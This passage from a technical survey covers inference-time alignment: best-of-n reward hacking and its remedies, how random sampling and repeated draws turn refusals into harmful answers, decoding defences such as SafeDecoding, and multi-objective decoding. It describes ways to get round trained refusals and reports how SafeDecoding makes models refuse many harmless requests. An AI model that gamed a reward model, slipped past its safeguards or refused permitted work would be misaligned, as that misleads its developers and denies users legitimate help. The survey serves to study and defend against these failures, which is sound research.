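These experiments measure where best-of-n peaks, but not whether another method could do better with the same reward model. Huang and colleagues proved that one can. Let ε² again be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers, and C the coverage coefficient for a good policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that policy's by at most

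R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n

leaving out constant factors. The part that shrinks with n reflects the risk that none of the draws is as good as the good policy's answers. The part that grows comes from the reward model's errors. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, so the mean squared error on the selected answers can be as large as n·ε², and its square root is ε·√n.

With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.56 at n = 100, falls to 0.31 at about n = 440, then rises to 1.0 at n = 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. The unavoidable shortfall, also calculated without its constant, is √(C·ε²), or about 0.03.

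Huang and colleagues proved that the difference is not just the result of a loose bound. In some cases, even with the best choice of n, the shortfall of best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while the unavoidable shortfall is proportional to ε. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would then shrink the unavoidable shortfall a thousandfold, but that of best-of-n only a hundredfold.

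Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which is ½(C − 1) when C is the coverage coefficient of the new policy. This penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where β is the weight of the new penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four equally likely answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β = 0.25. Then λ is 0.3, and the probabilities are 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. To sample from this policy, the program estimates λ from a batch of draws, then accepts or rejects answers with a probability proportional to their weight.

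The pessimistic policy's weights grow linearly with the score, while the tilted distribution's grow exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the pessimistic policy can make an answer at most 11 times as likely, while the tilted distribution can make one up to about 22,000 times as likely. Extra draws only bring the output closer to the target policy, so the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. With the right β, the method's shortfall is within a constant factor of the unavoidable one.

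The pessimistic sampler's advantage is smaller in experiments than in theory. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-n on mathematics and science questions, using the small model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models on three tests. The pessimistic sampler had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. They also used the best β for their own method but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws, which is likely past the point where its accuracy peaks. They had reason to expect a small difference, because their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

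### Counting wins instead

Block, who helped write that analysis, later reached a more favourable view of best-of-n with Sriraman. Sriraman and Block replace expected true reward with win rate and judge a reward model only by how it orders answers. Let η be the probability that it puts two random answers from π_ref in the wrong order, with disagreements about ties counting half. Leaving out constants, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of a good policy's by at most

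n·η·log(1/η) + E_m, with m = n/log(1/η)

E_m is the part of the good policy's probability that exceeds m times the probability under π_ref. Suppose the good policy gives half its probability to an answer that π_ref produces 1% of the time, and no other answer is more than ten times as likely as under π_ref. Then E₁₀ is 0.5 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.4, and E₅₀ is zero.

Sriraman and Block also proved that for any method that selects from samples, there are cases where the shortfall is at least proportional to the smallest possible value of m·η + E_m. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound. Best-of-n can still suffer from reward hacking, because the η term grows with n.

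One remedy is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top 1/M. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the program picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. As N grows, the output approaches that of rewind-and-repeat with a success rate of 1/16. In that limit, it wins 96.9% of comparisons under the proxy and has a KL divergence from π_ref of log 16, or 2.77 nats. More draws don't raise either number above these values. But a developer still has to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n can be tuned.

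The guarantee is weaker if the opponent is not π_ref, as in leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, where the opponent is often a strong model such as GPT-4. The term in η is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an answer to π_ref's probability for the same answer. L could be enormous for long answers.

### How both results can hold

The two theories measure performance differently, one by win rate and the other by reward. Suppose that 0.1% of the reference model's answers have a true reward of 1, and that the rest are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51. A method that always returns the best of the lower-reward answers beats π_ref in 99.9% of comparisons and earns a reward of 0.51. A method that always returns an answer with a reward of 1 wins 99.95% of the time. The win rates hardly differ, but the second method earns almost twice the reward. Huang and colleagues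 build their hardest cases from rare answers of this kind, where mistakes greatly reduce the reward but barely change the win rate.

With only the ordinary answers, by contrast, returning a middling answer instead of the best one lowers the reward by just 0.005 but lowers the win rate from almost 100% to 50%. The pessimistic policy is prone to this drop in win rate because it gives nearly equal weight to answers with nearly equal scores. Sriraman and Block proved that its shortfall in win rate can exceed that of their top-1/M rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

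A reward model can also do well on one measure of error and badly on the other. An error of 0.01 per answer is tiny as a squared error, but it is enough to change the order of answers whose true rewards all lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Conversely, a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have a large squared error because its scores are on the wrong scale.

Which result matters more depends on the use. Win rate suits a choice between two acceptable styles of reply, where people can say which they prefer but not by how much. It is a poor measure of safety because it counts a slightly dull answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both theories support best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

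### Tuning the strength of selection

Under both theories, developers still have to find the right strength. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They hedge against reward hacking by tuning how strongly soft best-of-n favours high scores.

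The HedgeTune program needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which stronger selection stops raising the average true reward. With soft best-of-n, this is the setting at which true reward and proxy rank are no longer correlated among the returned answers. If higher-ranked answers still have higher true rewards on average, the selection can be stronger.

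In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5%. From about 50 samples onward, tuned soft best-of-n earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test with trained proxies, the tuned method reached the peak reward and avoided the later decline. When a proxy ranked answers so badly that any selection did harm, the best setting returned a random sample.

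The same paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. It is just as vulnerable to a flawed reward model, so its average number of draws needs the same tuning.

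HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose, for example, that an answer is good if its proxy rank is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 61% of the time for n = 3, 5% for n = 45 and 99% for n = 5,000. The theorem does hold if true quality rises once and then falls as the proxy rank increases. Otherwise, a search could stop at the wrong peak.

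### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If reward models fail mainly on unusual answers, a program could lower the scores of those answers and leave the rest alone. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so its squared error serves as a measure of doubt. The method, called caution, selects the answer with the highest value of

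r(x, y) − γ·(prediction error)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

Yu, Wu and Block tested caution on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model that was prone to hacking. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy at the best n for each method and at n = 512.

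| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution with 512 draws did better than the reward model at its best n, so it improved the choice of answers as well as preventing the decline. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose scores had become misleading.

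Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty on unfamiliar text moved it to 996th. That solution also ignored the required answer format, while the answer favoured under the penalty was short, correct and in the right format. Such a penalty would favour the usual format whether or not the reasoning was sound. It could also rule out an excellent answer for being unusual.

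The choice of features mattered. When the network predicted the output of a random network instead, adding the penalty never raised peak accuracy on GSM8K above that of the reward model alone. A larger predictor reproduced the features more accurately but selected slightly worse responses, probably because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

### Adjusting to each prompt

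A single setting for all prompts will be too strong for some and too weak for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to each prompt's distribution of proxy scores. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it models the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). It estimates κ from the candidates with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values.

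With κ = 0.25, only 1 answer in 10,000 scores above 0.9, and the average score is 0.2. Selection can raise the score a lot, so the method behaves more like best-of-n. With κ = 4, 56% of answers score above 0.9, and the average is 0.8. Selection can add at most 0.2 to the average proxy score, which may not be worth the risk of reward hacking, so the method optimizes the proxy score less strongly.

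To move between the two, it uses a family of penalties called Tsallis divergences, which includes both KL and χ². Apart from a normalising shift, an answer whose score divided by the penalty weight is z then has the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·z)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes exponential, as in the tilted distribution, and at α = 2 it is linear, as in the pessimistic sampler. For z = 2, the weight is 7.4 near α = 1, 4 at α = 1.5 and 3 at α = 2. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of language and reward models. However, κ depends only on the proxy scores, so it can show how much there is to gain from selecting high scores but not whether those scores are right.

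### An experiment that could settle the dispute

More theorems are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because the two sides prove results about different goals. A better test would use open-ended requests and ask people both which of two answers is better and how good or harmful each one is. Researchers could draw up to about 10,000 answers per prompt from a current model, tune every method on separate prompts, and compare best-of-n with the top-1/M rule, the pessimistic sampler, tuned soft best-of-n and caution. They should also include a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model and stopped at its best point, because the finding that training reaches a higher peak is based on a gold model's scores, not people's judgments.

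The theoretical weakness of best-of-n would matter little in practice if, when well tuned, it matched the other methods on both win rate and average rating. But if it matched them only on win rate, because a few very bad answers lowered its average rating, developers would have good reason to use a more cautious method wherever such answers could do serious harm.

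## Whether safety holds under attack and under different sampling settings

A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it on the next attempt, because decoding usually draws each token at random. Its safety therefore depends partly on the sampling settings and how many times someone can ask.

### Rare failures and repeated draws

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request in 0.5% of draws. A test that draws one answer will get a refusal 199 times out of 200, but over 200 independent draws the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% needs 598 draws with no harmful answers.

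An average over many prompts also hides how the failures are distributed. If 1,000 prompts have an average failure rate of 0.5%, every prompt may fail 0.5% of the time, or ten prompts may fail half the time and the other 990 never. With one draw per prompt, a tester should expect five harmful answers in either case. With 200 draws per prompt, an attacker would get harmful answers to about 633 prompts in the first case and to ten in the second.

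Temperature changes how often a model fails to refuse. Suppose the model has two possible first tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance, and at temperature 1 it refuses 99.5% of the time, or at odds of 199 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the odds to their square root, about 14 to 1, so the model complies about 6.6% of the time instead of 0.5%. Lowering it to 0.5 squares the odds, and the model complies only about 0.0025% of the time.

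| Temperature | Compliant opening, one draw | At least one in 10 draws | At least one in 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 50% | over 99.9% |

Nucleus sampling can remove the compliant token. With p = 0.95 and temperature 1, the refusal token's probability exceeds the threshold, so the sampler keeps only that token. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 93.4%, so the sampler also keeps the compliant token.

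### What evaluation studies have measured

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows how often changing only the seed changed the label.

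| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but rounding differences on the graphics processors probably changed some of the text. The judge also gave identical answers different labels for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen2.5 gave the same greedy answer all five times.

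Many of the changes were mild. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied by topic. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label, which was true of 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright and none of the 15 about self-harm.

For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of all five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, depending on temperature. That is enough to find a model's usual behaviour, but a majority label hides less common answers, and an attacker may need only one harmful answer. If a model answers harmfully 0.5% of the time, 20 samples would include a harmful answer less than 10% of the time.

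In this study, higher temperatures made answers less consistent but did not raise average compliance, which was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some answers may have become too incoherent to count as help. Randomness can also turn compliance into refusal.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested only whether refusals turned into answers. For each of seven open models, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, most of which were harmful, and drew ten answers to each at higher temperatures. The table shows, for five of the models, how often at least one of the ten was coherent and not a refusal.

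| Model | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

This measure includes only requests the model initially refused, so random sampling can only make the result worse. The effect was smaller across all the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. Gemma 4 12B refused 95% of these requests both under greedy decoding and at temperature 2, while Llama's refusal rate fell from 92% to 86%.

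On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of samples at temperature 2 were coherent non-refusals. These failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every prompt had failed at that rate, 47% of them would have produced at least one such response in ten draws, but only 25% did.

Refusals also change their wording as temperature rises. On the same prompts, the share of Qwen2.5's answers that began with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. A program that identifies refusals by stock phrases would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of temperature.

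There is less evidence on the nucleus threshold (top-p). *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) varied the sampling settings of two reasoning models after safety training. Attacks generally succeeded more often at a higher temperature, top-p or top-k, and temperature mattered most. On WildJailbreak, attack success rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. Larsen switched top-p off. Howard and colleagues kept one setting per model, and had to replace Llama's default top-p of 0.9 because it produced gibberish in 70.5% of answers at temperature 1.5. High temperatures are a practical concern mainly because newer truncation rules keep the text readable.

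### Why the first tokens matter so much

A model that begins its answer with "I'm sorry, but I" will almost always go on to refuse, and one that begins by agreeing to help will almost always go on to help. In 2024 Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly shapes an answer's first few tokens. If random sampling or an attacker gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, the training does little to prevent a harmful answer. This shallow safety alignment would also explain why ALIGNBEAM got most of its benefit from the first three tokens.

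Qwen2.5's answers fit this account. Of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. A simple classifier using the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted whether the greedy answer would refuse. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The information needed to refuse is therefore present before the first token, but sampling can still move the answer away from the greedy refusal.

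Howard and colleagues' defence, refusal-gated decoding, uses this regularity. The program first decodes greedily and compares the text with a list of refusal openings. As soon as the text can no longer match any of them, the program discards it and samples normally from the prompt. If the text matches one, the program finishes the greedy refusal and returns it. At temperature 2, this cut the share of refusals that ten draws could break from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. It added 2–4% to the typical response time when the model did not refuse.

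The method also preserves needless refusals. Models answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than with ordinary sampling at the same temperature. The method gives no protection when the model already answers a request under greedy decoding, as it usually does after a successful jailbreak.

### SafeDecoding

Under attack, a model may give a compliant token the highest probability while tokens such as "I" or "Sorry" rank close behind. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) raises the probability of those tokens with a second model, the expert. The expert is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned with LoRA on the original's own refusals of 36 harmful requests after GPT-4 has filtered them.

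At each of the first two positions, the program lists the most likely tokens of both models and extends the lists until they have at least five tokens in common. Each shared token x then gets the weight

p(x) + α·(p_expert(x) − p(x)), with α = 3

and the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose that the original model gives "Sure" 60% and "I" 20%, while the expert gives them 45% and 40%. The new weights are 0.15 and 0.80, so odds of 3 to 1 for "Sure" become more than 5 to 1 for "I". From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

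The average success rate across six kinds of attack fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna 7B and from 10% to 1% on Llama 2 7B chat. Self-reminders reduced it only to 57% on Vicuna. The losses in quality and speed seemed small. MT-Bench scores fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2, and generation took 3% to 7% longer per token.

As with ALIGNBEAM, the success rates come from counting stock refusal phrases, which can miss responses that refuse at first and then comply. Xu and colleagues found 31 of these among 250 responses. They also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Vicuna's average scores fell from 3.6–4.9 without a defence to 1.1–1.4, so most of the improvement was real.

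MT-Bench understates the loss of helpfulness because it has few harmless requests that look harmful. Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on such requests with Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 2. They used only the direct requests from WildJailbreak, without the attacks.

| Test | Harmful refused, unmodified | Harmful refused, SafeDecoding | Harmless answered, unmodified | Harmless answered, SafeDecoding |
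|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 99.7% | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | 91.3% | 98.1% | 88.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 70.9% |

On JailbreakBench, SafeDecoding gained 13 points on harmful requests but lost 54 on harmless ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeDecoding because the available expert model was built for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. But the result fits the design, since an expert tuned only on refusals gets no training in when to answer.

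### Rewinding, penalising and filtering

In RAIN, which Yuhui Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes part of an answer, evaluates it, and then either continues or rewinds to try another continuation. Unlike SafeDecoding, RAIN can undo a bad opening after evaluating the text that follows, and it needs no second model. However, an attack that misleads the model about a request may also distort its evaluation.

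InferenceGuard, the method in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), comes with a guarantee that responses are safe "almost surely", meaning with probability approaching one. It searches for high-reward responses under a safety constraint and penalises continuations that would break it. The guarantee depends on the cost model that scores safety, so it doesn't cover harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. It also assumes a large enough penalty and an exact solution to the search problem, which a practical search only approximates. The paper reports a better trade-off between safety and reward than earlier inference-time methods achieve.

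Value-filtered decoding has a more modest guarantee, which limits how often the defence interferes with safe answers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the value function V of controlled decoding, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. V is the probability that the answer will be safe if the original model completes it. The method draws candidate tokens from the original model and accepts the first whose V is at least a threshold c. If every candidate falls short, it takes the one with the highest V. Tokens that pass keep their original relative probabilities.

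If p is the probability that the original model answers a prompt safely, the filter interferes with at most this share of its safe answers:

(c/(1−c))·((1−p)/p)

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1−V)/V, as the answer grows. Among answers that end safely, these odds stay constant on average, so the chance that they ever reach k times their starting value is at most 1/k. They start at (1−p)/p, and the filter acts when they exceed (1−c)/c. With p = 90%, the chance that the filter acts on an answer that would have ended safely is therefore at most 2.8% for c = 0.2 and 11% for c = 0.5. If an attack lowers p to 5%, the bound exceeds 100% even at c = 0.2, so it no longer guarantees anything.

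The bound also requires the true V, which nobody has. In practice, a small classifier estimates V from the model's hidden state. Einbinder and colleagues set c using a separate collection of safe answers, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. This works for new prompts from the same source as that collection, but attackers may use prompts that differ from it.

The next table shows the share of harmless answers on three sets of ordinary safety prompts. The last column gives the share of safe answers that the filter was allowed to change.

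| Prompts | Unmodified | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered | Safe answers it may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the rate of interference stayed close to the limit, so these gains came from settings that altered about half or more of the answers that were already safe. A change may be a single token and isn't necessarily a refusal. They report a balance of safety and helpfulness similar to or better than other decoding methods, but they did not count needless refusals or test jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B both judged the results and labeled the classifier's training data, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

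### Screening the request

A separate program can inspect the request before the model sees it. This needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, so it works with models that a company offers only through an interface. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds the result of the inspection to the prompt for the model to consider.

In the simpler version, a guard model with 4 billion parameters labels the request safe, controversial or unsafe and names the type of risk. If the label is unsafe, the program returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it puts a report of about 28 tokens before the request and passes both to the protected model. In the slower version, an agent can extract names and relationships, search for suspicious patterns and run other classifiers. It repeats these steps until it has enough evidence, then blocks the request or writes a report,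 typically of 130 to 350 tokens.

The table gives attack success against the final answers of Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, averaged over five kinds of attack.

| Requests | No defence | Guard model | Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent using GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 89% | 54% | 25% | 29% |
| GPTFuzz | 80% | 48% | 19% | 19% |

These figures also rely on checking answers for refusal phrases, which overstates the danger here. For one kind of attack on AdvBench, this method counted 82% of the undefended answers as successful attacks, but a judge model gave them an average harmfulness score of 1.00 out of 5, the safest possible. For the other four kinds, the average score was between 2.0 and 3.2 without a defence and between 1.2 and 2.3 with the guard model, so screening made the answers less harmful.

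A wrong report from the guard model may be worse than no report. In one case the guard model labelled a disguised request about identity theft as safe, and the protected model praised the request and offered suggestions. The agent either flagged or blocked the same request, depending on which model it used. Xu, Chang and colleagues did not measure helpfulness or needless refusals, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from general caution.

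### Who controls the decoder

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them without adding code. A decoding defence or a request screen protects only those who run it, and anyone who has the weights can choose the decoder and leave the defence out. This is a strong argument for building safety into the weights of open models.

A user can get around trained refusals by raising the temperature or drawing hundreds of answers, or remove them by fine-tuning the model. Refusal training still makes misuse take more effort, and how much more depends on how deeply it has changed the model.

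The argument has less force when a company hosts the model. The company then runs the decoder, so it can cap the temperature, limit repeated requests and screen each request, and users can't switch these measures off. It can also change a filter as soon as it learns of a new attack, without retraining the model. These controls work well alongside training, because refusal-gated decoding can only return refusals that the model has already learned.

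Defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them. SafeDecoding and safety context injection were both tested on fixed sets of attack prompts. Xu and colleagues expected people to design attacks against SafeDecoding, and suggested randomly varying α and the number of steered tokens to make such attacks harder to design.

To compare decoding defences with safety training, researchers could start from one model and use the same safety data for both approaches. They would train one copy of the model on the data, including on how to stop partway through a harmful answer. For a second copy, they would use the data to build a decoding defence and a request screen. A third version would combine the two approaches. All three should refuse harmless requests equally often, since a defence can block almost any attack by refusing nearly everything. Attackers would know how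 each defence works and have the same budget against each. The researchers would then draw at least 600 answers per prompt at several temperatures and nucleus thresholds, and have people check whole answers for harm, not just the opening words.

Researchers would need to run this test twice. In the hosted version, attackers could change only the prompt and the settings that a company would normally offer. If the decoding defence let through fewer harmful answers than the trained model did, companies would have good reason to rely on it. In the open-weights version, attackers could remove any added code and fine-tune the model. They could easily remove a decoding defence, so researchers would measure how much computation it takes to undo the safety training. If a few dollars' worth is enough, safety training gives open models little extra protection against a determined attacker.

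## Whether users should set the balance between objectives when the model runs

A programmer fixing a typo wants a one-line answer, while someone reading about a diagnosis, perhaps the same person on another day, may want every caveat. A model trained on one averaged reward gives both the same compromise. Developers could train a separate model for every balance, but three objectives with weights in steps of 10% would already require 66 models. Supporters of decoding-time control would instead train one model or scorer per objective and let users choose the weights when the model runs.

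### The product of the policies

Suppose that each policy π_i is the tilted distribution for one reward r_i, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and that all the policies share the same π_ref and β. A user picks weights w_i that add up to 1 and wants the tilted distribution for the combined reward Σ_i w_i·r_i. As in decoding-time realignment, exp(r_i/β) is proportional to π_i/π_ref, so

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·Π_i (π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_i) = Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

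π_ref cancels because the weights add up to 1. The best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is therefore the product of the single-reward policies, each raised to its weight and then rescaled. Nobody has to retrain anything or even know the rewards.

Suppose one policy gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. Multiplying the policies at equal weights gives the first token √(0.8·0.3) ≈ 0.49 and the second √(0.2·0.7) ≈ 0.37, which rescale to 57% and 43%. Averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same result, 55% and 45%. The two rules differ much more when one policy gives a token almost no probability. If the policies give a token 50% and 0.01%, averaging gives it 25%, but multiplying gives it 1%.

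Like proxy-tuning, the rule is exact only for whole answers, but decoders apply it token by token. Suppose both policies choose between openings A and B with equal probability. They agree on everything that follows B. After A there are two possible endings, which one policy gives 90% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 90%. The geometric mean for each ending is √(0.9·0.1) = 0.3, so A's endings total 0.6, while B's total 1. Over whole answers, B should therefore be chosen 62.5% of the time. The token-by-token rule chooses it only 50% of the time, because rescaling after each token discards the information that the policies disagree after A. Chan and colleagues found that for combination rules that favour agreement, following the whole-text distribution more closely also improved task performance.

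### Multi-objective decoding and weight merging

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned the product rule into a method called MOD. At each position, MOD picks the token with the highest weighted sum of the policies' log-probabilities. Decoding-time realignment is the special case with two policies, one of which is π_ref.

The main alternative to MOD is rewarded soups, which averages the models' weights instead of their predictions. The merged model runs as fast as a single model, but the originals must share an architecture and a starting point, whereas MOD requires only a shared vocabulary. Shi and colleagues proved that averaging weights can miss the best policy whatever proportions the user sets. For example, attention layers multiply two matrices, Q and K, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour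 unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. Models tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, and merging often works well.

The main test of MOD used versions of Llama 2 7B tuned separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups, which merges the models' parameters. MOD also beat merging on every pair of objectives, but on harmlessness and humour it fell behind models retrained for each balance.

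Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one on general feedback.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general) | Reasoning | School mathematics | Coding | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1% | 33.0% | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Safety model | 48.3% | 45.5% | 26.2% | 0% |
| General model | 49.4% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 1.1% |
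| MOD, about a third each | 55.7% | 48.5% | 22.0% | 0.01% |
| MOD, 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0% | 44.0% | 45.1% | 0.6% |

The last combination was better at coding than any of the three models, but a combination with equal weights was worse than all three. A user could hardly have predicted either result from the weights.

### Scorers that adapt to the user

MOD has to run every tuned model at each token. GenARM avoids tuning the main model, but it still needs a separate reward model for each objective. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model that takes the user's weights as input. A small matrix inside the reward model changes with these weights. Training covers many weightings, so the model learns to balance objectives as well as to favor just one.

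They tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned Llama model, and scored its answers with two existing reward models. In the table, "range" is the hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method can match or exceed at some setting. "Match" is the average reward when each answer is scored with the weights the user asked for. A 7-billion-parameter scorer guided both sizes of Alpaca. At the larger size, "MOD" refers to a variant that steers with small tuned models.

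| Method | Range, 7B | Match, 7B | Range, 65B | Match, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 121.7 | 3.46 |

GenARM could produce good compromises between objectives, and over a wider range than MOD, but it matched the requested balance less closely and often missed it. When users set the balance, a close match matters at least as much as a wide range.

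The method in *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written description of what the user wants. Its reward model converts the description into weights on a set of learned features and uses them to rescore the ten most likely tokens at each step. The researchers compared PAD with nine other methods, including MOD, two kinds of weight merging and plain prompting. When they steered towards helpfulness, harmlessness or humour separately, GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers to the base model's 84% of the time on one set of prompts, compared with 74% for MOD and 78% for prompting, which requires no training.

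When PAD pursued all three objectives together, its win rate was 78%, compared with 81% for one of the merging methods. But PAD's reward-model score was higher, at 0.85 compared with −0.09 for that method, so which one did better depends on the measure. PAD also beat prompting on eight combinations of traits, such as expert and creative, that it had not seen in training. This partly answers the objection in *MATO* (2026) that test-time methods need a new token-level reward model whenever preferences change.

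### Protecting the worst objective, or setting a floor

Some researchers would rather not ask for weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, treat decoding as a game in which an opponent picks the least favourable weights:

max_π min_w Σ_g w_g·V_g(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

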